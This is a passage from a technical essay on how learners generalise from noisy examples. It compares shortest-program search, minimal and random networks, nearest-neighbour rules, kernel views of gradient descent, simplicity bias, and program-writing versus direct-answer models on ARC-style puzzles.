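so 10% noise gives 18%, against a best possible 10%. Both figures count disagreements with test labels that contain the same noise. Measured against correct answers, the program is wrong on 10% of new cases and the true rule on none.

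The proof starts by constructing a program that fits the examples. Suppose these are 1,000 different numbers of up to 20 binary digits (just over a million are possible), labelled by divisibility by 3, and 100 of the labels are wrong. One program that fits consists of `x%3==0` and a list of the 100 exceptions. The list takes 2,000 bits, at 20 bits per exception. Most of those bits are used to identify the exceptions among all possible numbers, but to fit exactly, a program only has to reproduce the given labels for the 1,000 training numbers and may do anything elsewhere.

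A cheaper program uses a patch, a function that returns 1 where the rule's answer should be reversed and 0 elsewhere. If we fill in a patch at random, giving each number a 1 with probability L, the chance that it is right for all m examples is

L^(Lm) · (1 − L)^((1−L)m) = 2^(−mH(L))

Here a random patch has about a one in 2^469 chance of working. A numbered list of somewhat more than 2^469 random patches will therefore probably contain one that works, and the program can specify that patch by its number, the seed, which takes about 485 bits.

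The program must also be able to produce the list. Manoj and Srebro knew of no explicit formula that works with such short seeds, so they proved that a suitable list exists and wrote the search for it into the program. The program checks every possible list in a fixed order and stops at the first one that has a working patch for every possible set of 1,000 numbers with 100 errors. These instructions are short, but no person would add them to a six-character test to reverse a hundred answers, and no computer could carry them out. A single list is a table with about 2^505 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the number of possible tables is 2 raised to that number.

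The patch does harm because it also reverses the rule's answer for about a tenth of new numbers. A noisy test label disagrees with the program when either the patch or the noise, but not both, has reversed the answer, which happens with probability 2L(1 − L). The program with the explicit list changes only the answers on its list, so it makes no mistakes on new numbers. Once there are enough examples to outweigh the fixed length of the search instructions, a preference for short programs selects the program with the patch, which is the less accurate of the two exact fits.

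Manoj and Srebro also showed that no other program of about the same length avoids the harm. If a fraction L of the m training labels are wrong, encoding the errors takes mH(L) bits, where H is the binary entropy function, and the shortest program is hardly longer than that. It has almost no bits left to record which inputs were in the training set, so it cannot treat them differently from new ones. Since it reverses the rule's answer on a fraction L of the training inputs, it must do so on about the same fraction of new inputs.

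If the errors depend on the input, for instance because the person labelling finds some cases harder, a weaker guarantee holds. By the counting argument for short programs, a k-bit program that fits n examples has an error of at most about 1 − 2^(−k/n). Here k is about nH(L), so the limit is

1 − 2^(−H(L))

or about 28% at 10% noise. Manoj and Srebro left open whether any source of data actually pushes the error above 18%. Some kinds of noise do no extra harm. If the labels of one case in five are pure coin tosses and the rest are correct, L is 10%, and the shortest program's error also tends to 10%.

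### The smallest network and a random network

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves the same two limits for networks that a computer could run. These networks take binary inputs, have weights of 0 or 1, and consist of units that switch on when a weighted sum passes a threshold. A small network supplies the true labels, and noise flips some of them. One learner returns the network with the fewest weights among those that fit all the examples. The other redraws all the weights at random until the network fits. With independent noise, the error of both learners tends to 2L(1 − L).

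The construction resembles the patched program. One part of the network copies the teacher, another part is the patch, and two final layers reverse the teacher's answer wherever the patch outputs 1. Harel and colleagues built the patch from known techniques for generating pseudo-random bits, which avoids the search through tables. The patch has 14 layers and, for large training sets, little more than one weight per bit of noise.

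The random network can have many more weights than there are examples. Each unit has a scale factor, and a factor of zero disconnects the unit from its inputs, so its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. The probability that a random network fits therefore falls with the number of units rather than with the much larger number of weights.

The theorem applies only to networks with at least 16 layers, and for a million examples the layers must be more than about 30,000 units wide. The error bound for arbitrary noise also weakens quickly if weights can take more values. With four possible values and 10% noise, it is 48%, barely better than guessing. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the random-network result to continuous weights and the activation function max(0, z), but its bound is looser still. Apart from logarithmic factors, that bound is the noise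 rate multiplied by the network's width, so it is informative only when very few labels are wrong. It worsens again if the training set grows too large.

Neither theorem describes gradient descent, which does not look for the smallest network or draw networks at random. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) avoids gradient descent in its experiments because the method may favour particular regions among the networks that fit. The image networks of Mallinar and colleagues nevertheless behaved as the theorems would predict, with an error against correct labels close to the noise rate. This agreement is suggestive, but the theorems do not explain it.

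Manoj and Srebro's result for programs has a similar gap, because a practical search considers only programs that finish in reasonable time, and their program does not. They note that a fast generator with equally short seeds would extend their result to a learner that picks the fastest program that fits the data. Harel and colleagues' patch is fast, but their proof covers only their own type of network.

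### The nearest-neighbour rule has the same limit

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart analysed the nearest-neighbour rule in 1967. As examples fill the space of inputs, the closest stored example comes so near to a new case that the two almost always have the same true answer. The stored label and the test label are each wrong with probability L, and they disagree when exactly one is wrong, so the error again tends to 2L(1 − L).

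The shortest program, the smallest network, a random network and a nearest-neighbour lookup of stored answers all end up with an error of 18% at 10% noise. This supports the view that whether a hypothesis is written as code or as weights matters less than the preference that selects it. But the learners need very different numbers of examples to reach that error. For the shortest program, the number grows in proportion to the length of the true rule, plus a fixed allowance for the search instructions. The nearest-neighbour lookup needs examples that densely cover the inputs.

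With the 1,000 noisy numbers, the closest stored number is again no guide to divisibility by 3, so the nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with about 46% of noisy test labels. Always answering "false" would disagree with only 37%. The nearest-neighbour rule would reach 18% only if the training set contained nearly every number in the range. Smoother problems need fewer examples, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Mitra estimates that his weighted version needs about a million examples for 90% accuracy when ten numbers effectively describe each input. By the same formula, twenty numbers would require 100 billion examples. However, neighbour methods can work even when no short rule exists, which helps with tasks such as recognising cats.

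### Trading length against training error

A learner can avoid the extra error by accepting some mistakes on the training examples. It then looks for a program that is both short and mostly right. A standard version, structural risk minimisation, chooses the program with the lowest value of

training error + √(length in bits / number of examples)

For the 1,000 noisy numbers, the candidates compare as follows.

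| Program | Bits | Training labels it gets wrong | New numbers it gets wrong, against correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" (`0` in Python) | 8 | about 367 | 33% | 0.46 |
| `x%3==0` | 48 | 100 | none | 0.32 |
| The rule with a seeded patch | 533, plus the search instructions | 0 | about 10% | above 0.73 |
| The rule with a list of exceptions | about 2,050 | 0 | none | 1.43 |

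The true rule has the lowest score even though it gets 100 training labels wrong. As the number of examples grows, this method's error approaches that of the best program of any fixed length, regardless of the noise.

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out how much weight length should receive. Their learner minimises

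λ · length + m · H(training error)

At λ = 1, this is roughly the number of bits in a message that transmits the program and then corrects its mistakes. This weight penalises long programs too little. In the example, the plain rule needs 469 bits for corrections and the patched program needs about as many for its seed, so the two nearly tie. Peter Grünwald and John Langford showed in 2004 that this weight can leave the learner with more error than necessary. Zhu and Srebro calculated the worst case exactly, and it is the same 1 − 2^(−H(L)), or 28% at 10% noise. The extra error vanishes if λ grows like the square root of the number of examples, but if λ grows in proportion to that number, the learner may choose a program that is too simple.

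When λ is near zero, the learner must fit every example, and how well it generalises depends heavily on the description language. Zhu and Srebro construct a language in which each hypothesis copies one digit of the input. One hypothesis has a very short description and is right 90% of the time, but it cannot fit all the examples because the language has no way to add a patch for the errors. Infinitely many other hypotheses are much worse, but one of them will fit all the examples by luck. The learner therefore chooses a bad hypothesis, whose error can come arbitrarily close to 100%. In an ordinary programming language, any rule can be combined with a patch of about mH(L) bits, so the shortest program that fits is no worse than tempered.

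Stopping a network's training early can have a similar benefit. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network on noisy data whose true answer was always 1. Early in training, the network's error on new cases came close to the minimum. Once its training error fell below the noise level, further training could only fit the noise, and the error on new cases rose until it settled at a tempered level. Stopping image networks at the best moment also kept their errors low, even when many labels were flipped.

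## How trained networks fill in between examples, and which functions they favour

The theorems about exact fits do not cover gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all networks in use. Its behaviour is easiest to work out for very wide networks, because they have so many weights that each one needs to change only slightly.

### A prediction as a weighted sum of training answers

As long as the weights move only slightly, the output changes in proportion to each movement. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of its slopes, one for each weight. If the errors on the training examples are e₁, …, eₙ, one step of gradient descent changes the output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set, by

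−η · (e₁K(x, x₁) + … + eₙK(x, xₙ)), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

Here η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. K is a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. Two inputs are similar if their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Correcting the network's answer for one photograph of a cat therefore shifts its answer for every photograph that is similar in this sense.

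At the end of training, the output at x is the starting output plus a sum of the same form, a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ), where the a's make the network reproduce the training answers. If the starting output is zero, every prediction is a weighted sum of those answers. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced K, the "neural tangent kernel", in 2018. The description is exact only if the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and takes infinitely small steps, as *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) sets out.

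Such a sum works well when similar inputs have similar answers, and it can go badly wrong when they don't. The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones. Take the eight strings of three bits, leave one out of the training set, and code the two possible answers as +1 and −1. Suppose that the kernel halves with each bit in which two strings differ. Solving for the a's then gives these weights for the seven training answers:

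- +1/2 for each of the three strings that differ from the missing one in one bit
- −1/4 for each of the three that differ in two bits
- +1/8 for the string that differs in all three

If the intended rule is "the first bit is 1", the sum comes to 5/8 of the correct answer, so it has the right sign. If the rule is parity, changing any one bit reverses the answer, and the sum comes to −19/8 times the correct answer. The learner then fits every case it has seen but gets the one remaining case wrong by a wide margin.

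The kernel view describes a network whose measure of similarity between inputs stays fixed during training. In real, finite networks, the kernel changes as the network learns features suited to the task. Even so, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* that fixed kernels share many properties of real networks, including low error on standard image collections and the ability to memorise random answers.

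### Slow patterns before fast ones

The kernel also determines the order in which a network learns. The errors on the training examples are a sum of separate patterns, each of which shrinks like e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ is a rate specific to the pattern. In networks that use the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, the patterns that vary slowly from one input to the next usually shrink fastest. Ronen Basri and colleagues showed in 2019 that a two-layer ReLU network with inputs spread evenly around a circle takes time roughly proportional to k² to learn a wave with k cycles.

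Suppose the target is sin θ + sin 10θ. The network takes about a hundred times as long to learn sin 10θ as sin θ, so when training has removed 99% of the error in sin θ, it has removed less than 5% of the error in sin 10θ. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues observed the same order in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), where they trained a deeper network on a sum of ten sine waves. It learned the lower-frequency waves first, even when the higher-frequency ones had larger amplitudes.

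This order affects how a network fills gaps. At nine evenly spaced points on the circle, sin θ and sin 10θ have the same values, so examples at those points cannot distinguish them. A network that learns slow patterns before fast ones returns something close to sin θ. A search for short programs would also favour sin θ, because `sin(x)` is shorter than `sin(10*x)`. The order also helps explain why stopping training early kept the image networks described above from fitting label noise. An isolated wrong label is a fast variation, so the network fits it late.

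For strings of bits, a slow function is one that seldom changes when a single bit changes. Parity changes every time, so it is the fastest function. The failure with three bits therefore extends to strings of any length and to any kernel that depends only on the number of differing bits and learns parity last. When trained on the parity of every string but one, such a kernel predicts the wrong sign for the missing string.

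### Straight lines beyond the data

A ReLU network's output is a straight line beyond its last bend, but in principle that bend could lie far outside the training range. Xu and colleagues proved that the output straightens much sooner in two-layer ReLU networks trained under the kernel conditions. In a fixed direction from the origin, the slope at distance t differs from a constant by an amount of order 1/t. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

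A network trained on sin x from −π to π should therefore continue beyond that range with a slope of about −1, the slope of the sine at π. It would predict about −3.1 at 2π and about −28 at 10π, but the correct value at both points is 0.

Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. The networks did extrapolate linear functions, provided the training examples lay in every direction from the origin. In theory, 2d examples are enough for a linear function of d inputs, with one on each side of the origin along each axis. Errors were much larger when one input never varied during training, or when some inputs were always negative. Xu and colleagues compare these gaps in the training data to a photograph collection that shows camels only in deserts, and so lacks some combinations of features.

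Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured both sides of the boundary with small networks trained on x² between −3 and 3. Inside the range, increasing the training set from 5 points to 150 reduced the error of a twelve-unit ReLU network from 0.399 to 0.052. The network already used ten of its twelve possible bends with 5 points, so the additional data mostly moved the bends to better places. Outside the range, the result depended on the type of unit:

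| Unit | Behaviour beyond the range from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Continues roughly along the tangent, 6x − 9 on the right, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36 |
| Sigmoid, which levels off on both sides | Flattens near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |
| GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in language models | Reaches about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where x² is 40,000 |

A ReLU network extrapolated |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, with almost no error. Xu and colleagues likewise found that two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic functions, whereas four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. So a network can extrapolate when the target is made of the same pieces as the network and the training data show how those pieces fit together. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth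 with fifty teeth, but if trained on only three, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

Large classifiers may behave differently far from their data. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight collections of shifted data, in which the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant, close to the single answer that minimises the average training loss. A constant output is less conspicuous than one that follows a straight line to extreme values, but it also fails to continue the intended rule.

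### Do networks interpolate?

Chollet argues in the Keras Blog post that every layer must be a smooth and continuous transformation because gradient descent needs slopes to follow. A network can therefore only morph one space into another. He compares the way a trained network transforms its inputs to uncrumpling a paper ball, with each layer as one movement. The transformation is reliable only where training examples are dense, a limit he describes as local generalisation. To learn how to land a rocket on the moon, he writes, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed after one or a few, an ability he calls extreme generalisation.

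Continuity by itself does not exclude exact rules. A network whose inputs are bits never has to answer for anything between 0 and 1, so its output there can be whatever is convenient. If s is the number of ones in a string, the function

s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − 2·max(0, s − 3) + …

zigzags continuously between 0 and 1. At every whole number it equals 0 if s is even and 1 if s is odd. A ReLU network with about as many units as the string has bits can therefore compute parity without error. In 2017 Chollet also named a task that he thought networks could not learn from any amount of data: reading a product manager's description of some software and producing the code. Language models now do this routinely. The stronger part of his argument is about density. Many continuous functions pass through the examples, and far from them little determines which one training returns.

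Chollet attributes generalisation to learning an approximation of the data's "latent manifold" and interpolating on it. This account comes from the chapter summary that Manning, his publisher, provides for the 2025 edition of his book. A manifold here is a curved surface inside a larger space. Nearly all arrangements of 784 grey pixels look like static, and handwritten digits occupy a thin surface among them, along which slant, thickness and shape change gradually. Moving along the surface from one 4 to a different 4 passes through legible 4s, while averaging the two pixel by pixel gives a blurred double image. Chollet's claim is about this surface rather than the space of pixels, so it can be consistent with Balestriero and colleagues' finding that new pictures almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training set.

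Balestriero and colleagues anticipated a defence of this kind and repeated their test in a learned space, using the 512 numbers that ResNet18, an image network trained on a large photograph collection, computes for each picture. When they kept 10 of those numbers, at least 90% of the test pictures in each of three collections lay inside the hull of the training pictures. When they kept 30, most test pictures fell outside, even though the network had arranged its classes neatly. The share inside was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for the large photograph collection and zero for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs.

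The hull is a poor test of Chollet's claim even in a learned space, because the surface may be curved there too. Suppose all inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 and the training set contains 100 evenly spaced points. A new point on the circle halfway between two neighbours lies 0.0005 outside the hull, which is a polygon with 100 corners, and has a training example close by on either side. Under the hull definition, predicting at this point is extrapolation, even though it is interpolation along the circle. Balestriero and colleagues also found in simulations that whether new points fall inside the hull depends on the number of dimensions that the data spread across, even if the data lie on a single winding curve.

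In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) tried to flatten that curved surface by training a second network to compress the activity of an image network's last hidden layer into as few numbers as possible. It needed only a few numbers, and fewer for better classifiers. In the compressed space, most test pictures did lie inside the hull of the training pictures, but a picture's distance from the training set predicted accuracy better than whether it lay inside the hull.

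Once the terms are defined, both sides can accept that new pictures lie outside the hull in pixel space and that networks do best near their training data. They still disagree about where the learned space comes from and how far it reaches. Chollet's claim that networks interpolate explains nothing if every success counts as interpolation in some suitable space. For example, deciding whether a number is divisible by 3 becomes interpolation if the input is the number's remainder, but that input already contains the rule. The claim has content only if there are spaces that gradient descent cannot find from the examples. The only way to test this is to train networks on particular rules and examine what they learn.

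### The same network on real and random labels

Chollet's shuffled digits are a small version of an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 as *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. An image network with about 1.6 million weights still fitted all the labels exactly, and took only moderately longer than it did with the real ones. On test pictures it was right 10% of the time, the same as guessing. When the same network was trained the same way on the real labels, it also fitted them exactly, but it was right on 86% of test pictures.

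A construction from the same work shows that a network with only 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights. The construction projects the inputs onto a line in a direction that keeps them apart, then places one ReLU bend just before each input. The first bend alone determines the output at the first input along the line. The second bend adjusts the output at the second input without changing the output at the first, and so on along the line.

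So the limits of what a network can represent do not explain why it generalises. The network that classified 86% of test pictures correctly could have fitted the same training labels and misclassified nearly every test picture. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it generalised because of restraints deliberately added to training. Test accuracy was 86.0% with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, and 85.8% without it. Most of the preference for functions that generalise therefore had to come from the architecture, gradient descent itself, or both.

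### Random weights and simple functions

Mingard and colleagues looked for the preference before any training. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one, a case small enough to survey. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. They estimated each function's complexity with a method related to file compression, which gives low values to lists with many repeated stretches.

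Researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. Some simple functions appeared repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened in so few draws if all functions were equally likely. A function's probability was at most about 2^(−aK+b), where K is its estimated complexity and a and b are constants, so this upper bound fell exponentially as complexity rose.

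Most networks have a bias towards simple functions, which makes it hard to show that this bias causes good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues therefore varied the bias in a network that used tanh, an S-shaped activation function. When the spread of the random weights is large, such a network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Increasing the spread from 1 to 8 weakened the bias without changing which functions the network could represent.

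They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the fit was exact, starting from 1,000 sets of random weights, and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the examples did no better than guessing. On simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. It usually returned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually returned a more complex one. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

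Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times more often than the average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, since there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has probability 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, so that each function has probability 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of a level grows as 2^(0.2K). The learner then mostly finds complex functions, and a random draw is about 1,000 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 50.

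A further test discarded every function whose complexity was above a ceiling. When the ceiling was below the target's complexity, the networks usually could not fit the examples. The random learner did best with the ceiling at the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as the ceiling rose. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because the network seldom learned the complex functions that a higher ceiling allowed.

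Gradient descent and random drawing gave similar results here, although they are different procedures. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of drawing a function of that complexity by an estimate of the chance that such a function fits the examples. This predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The result lends some support to the theorems about randomly drawn networks that fit the examples, which otherwise seem remote from practice.

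The experiments on pictures are less conclusive. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and again a wider spread of starting weights led to more test errors. But they had to use a different measure of complexity, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. A function with few boundaries is smooth, but it need not have a short description. Widening the spread also makes a network treat nearby inputs as unrelated. The extra errors may therefore come from a loss of smoothness, in which case they are not evidence about short programs.

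### Proofs about small weights and depth

In several recent proofs, researchers try to connect the functions that networks favour with description length. Musat proved that, for looped networks, the smallest total weight needed for a function grows with the function's Kolmogorov complexity. It follows that, if the strength of weight decay suits the task, the best possible network nearly minimises the number of bits needed to describe the function plus the number needed to correct its errors. Zhu and Srebro wrote this trade-off as λ = 1, and it penalises length too little when the labels are noisy.

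Musat also looked for a counterpart to the random draws of Mingard and colleagues, but his partial results are negative. He considered ever larger looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small total weight approaches zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network drawn produces no output. A preference for small weights therefore differs from a preference created by random drawing, even if both favour simple functions in some networks.

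Most networks do not loop. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) covers one common kind, the residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Jacot compares these networks with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and examines how many gates a circuit needs to approximate a function to within an error ε. If the number grows like ε^(−γ) with γ above 2, halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo" because halving the error of an average of random samples takes four times as many samples.

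In this regime the sum of several functions is never much more complex than its parts taken together. This property, a form of convexity, would in principle let gradual improvement reach a small circuit without getting stuck. The complexity measure for networks is based on multiplying the size of each weight by its effect on the output and adding up the products. If the sum is R, one can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections, change the output by no more than about ε, and translate what remains into a circuit. Conversely, Jacot builds a network with a small R from small circuits. The two translations do not match perfectly, so minimising R may give a circuit with as many gates as the square of the minimum number, or about a million where 1,000 would be enough.

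The result also requires the function to be smooth enough that nearby inputs have nearby outputs, and ordinary weight decay reduces a different measure from the one used here. Jacot proves nothing about whether gradient descent reaches the minimum. Gate count also differs from program length, because a circuit has to contain every repetition of a loop. Jacot acknowledges that the smallest circuit is a worse guide than the shortest program when a short program has to run for many steps.

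Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves that as layers are added to a deep-layered machine, the distribution of its outputs approaches algorithmic probability, the weighting of about 2^(−k) for a k-bit program that Solomonoff's predictor uses. With still more layers, the machine collapses onto the two constant functions, "true" and "false", so more depth favours simple functions only up to a point. In the picture experiments of Mingard and colleagues, additional layers weakened the preference for simple functions when the starting weights were widely spread, because they pushed the network further into the chaotic regime. Fink's theorem concerns the machine's distribution of outputs, not what training selects from it.

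### Simple for a network and short in Python

None of this shows that a network prefers functions that are short in a high-level language. The exponential rule of Mingard and colleagues sets only an upper limit on each function's probability, so complex functions are improbable for a random network, but some simple functions may also be improbable.

If x is a list of bits, the Python expression `sum(x)%2` computes its parity in 8 characters, or 64 bits. By the counting bound, 980 random examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, whether the strings have 30 bits or 3,000. A ReLU network can also represent parity with a modest number of units, as the zigzag function shows, but learning it by gradient descent is difficult.

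*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah, gives a general reason why gradient-based training struggles to learn parities. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. There are 2^n such parities, and any two agree on exactly half of all strings, so knowing how well one fits gives no hint about another. The target affects the slope of the loss for a given weight only through its correlation with a single function, the sensitivity of the output to that weight. The squares of this function's correlations with all 2^n parities add up to no more than its average square. The correlation with a typical parity is therefore at most about 2^(−n/2) of the function's size. For 30 bits that is one part in 33,000, and for 100 bits it is about one part in 10^15, which would be undetectable amid the random variation between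 examples.

This argument applies to a typical subset. Networks can learn the parity of the few subsets that contain only a handful of bits, sometimes in the late jump known as grokking, and a designer who knows the rule can still choose helpful starting weights. Elimination, as in school algebra, can easily find the subset from the same examples, because each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than n examples are usually enough.

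Some functions are also easy for a network to learn but require a long Python program. One example is a rule that multiplies each of 784 pixels by its own arbitrary coefficient, adds up the results and checks whether the total is positive. A single-layer network can represent this rule directly, and gradient descent learns linear rules easily. A program has to list the coefficients, which takes 12,544 bits at 16 bits each. Many perceptual tasks are more like this one than like parity.

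A network may also learn to rely on an easy feature that happens to predict the training labels, which researchers call a shortcut. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In one class the digit was always 0 and the vehicle a car, and in the other the digit was 1 and the vehicle a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. When the experimenters shuffled the digits in the test set, the trained networks did no better than guessing, although the vehicles still identified the class. Shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference, because the networks had learned to use only the digits.

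A search for short programs would probably make the same choice here, since telling 0 from 1 takes less code than telling a car from a truck. In the desert photographs, "mostly sand-coloured" is easier to write than any definition of a camel. A preference for simple functions or short programs cannot identify the intended rule when a simpler one fits every example.

Texture can be easy for a neural network to detect but hard for a short program. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, their answer matched the shape 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, the figure was 22%. No short Python program recognises elephant skin, but the skin was an easier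 cue than shape for this network, which can detect texture by combining many small patches without relating distant parts of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on pictures whose textures they had replaced at random, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of answers based on shape rose to 81%.

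## Experiments that give the same examples to networks and to program search

Parity is easy for a short program and hard for gradient descent, while the reverse is true of a rule with 784 arbitrary coefficients. Theorists picked these cases to make a point, so we can't use them to judge how often each kind of learner does better. Researchers can measure that by giving both learners the same examples of many rules and counting the rules that each gets right. Few experiments make a clean comparison, because the learners usually also differ in how they search, how much computation they use or what their designers built in.

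### Writing a program or giving the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, came closest to a matched comparison. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on the same ARC-style puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program that turns each input grid into its output grid, while the other learned to produce the missing output grid directly.

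The training puzzles came from 100 Python programs that Li and colleagues wrote by hand. Each program solved one ARC training puzzle and could also generate new input grids for it. Another language model recombined these programs into 100,000 new puzzles. On 400 ARC puzzles held back for testing, with two attempts at each, the program writer solved 18.8% and the direct predictor 15.3%.

The two models mostly solved different puzzles. Li and colleagues combined them by using the direct answer only when no program fitted the examples, and the combination solved 26.5%. So at most about 30 puzzles can have been solved by both models, although each solved between 60 and 75. Because separately trained networks differ somewhat by chance, the experimenters repeated the training from different random starts. Models that wrote programs still solved much the same puzzles as one another, and so did models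 that predicted answers directly. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a technical report on that year's competition, describes the same split among the entries.

On a further collection, which groups puzzles by concept, programs did better at counting and at puzzles that combined several concepts. Direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical, which is easy to see but hard to define.

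The overall scores are a less reliable guide than the split, because they depend on how much computation each model gets during the test. The program writer produced 2,048 programs per puzzle and discarded those that failed on the examples, a check that isn't possible for a direct answer. In a version of a later, larger system that used less computation, with a few hundred programs per puzzle, the program writer solved 14% and the direct predictor 32%. With 20,000 programs per puzzle and a majority vote, the program writer reached 38%. The direct predictor reached 43% when it briefly trained on each puzzle's own examples and compared its answers across altered versions of the puzzle. The scores also depended on the quality of the training puzzles. When a weaker language model wrote the puzzle descriptions, the program writer fell to 11.1% and the direct predictor only to 13.5%, which reversed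 their order.

This comparison also differs from the one in the worked example. A neural network wrote the programs, and in the main experiment neither model adjusted its weights to fit a puzzle's examples. Both had learned from many earlier puzzles what to do with a new set of examples. The experiment isolates the effect of the answer's form, because the two models had the same architecture, starting weights and training puzzles. Form still made a lasting difference, which counts against the view that only the preference among hypotheses matters. However, Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited training puzzles the two models should in theory converge.

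### A formula taken out of a network

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) extracted a short formula from a trained network, then tested the formula and the network on cases outside the training range. Their data were 215,854 halos (clumps of dark matter) from a simulation of the universe. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is, given the properties of that halo and its neighbours.

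The experiment used a graph network, which has separate parts for pairs and for individual objects. One part computes a "message" for each pair of neighbouring halos. The network adds up the messages that reach a halo, and another part turns the total into a prediction. Training penalised large messages, and in the end only one number in each message carried information.

A genetic algorithm then looked for short formulas that reproduced each part. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes random changes to them and retains the ones that score best. Treating the parts separately makes the search far smaller. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, a search for both at once faces a billion billion combinations, while two separate searches face a billion each. The result was

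density ≈ C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

where M is the halo's mass, the C's are fitted constants, and e is a sum over neighbours in which heavier and closer halos count for more.

To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of halos and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. They obtained a formula of the same form and fitted its constants to the halos they had used to train the network.

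| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

Within the training range, the network's error was about a fifth lower than the formula's, presumably because the network had learned real detail that the formula's seven constants cannot express. On the densest halos, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by a tenth.

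This is one split of one simulation, so it is more an illustration than a general result. The formula's constants were also fitted afresh to the data, so the formula is not just a shorter way of writing the network's function. Extraction can fail if the network isn't restricted in the right way. In simulations of particles with known forces, Cranmer and colleagues checked whether the network's messages corresponded to those forces. When each message could contain 100 unrestricted numbers, the true forces accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the most active ones. When they limited each message to two or three numbers, matching the dimensions of the simulated space, the figure was at least 94%.

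### Program learners and people on list rules

When there are only a few examples, the difficulty for program search is often finding the right program among so many. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) compared six program learners with 389 people on 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. An easy rule repeats every element, so [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. A harder one returns the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements.

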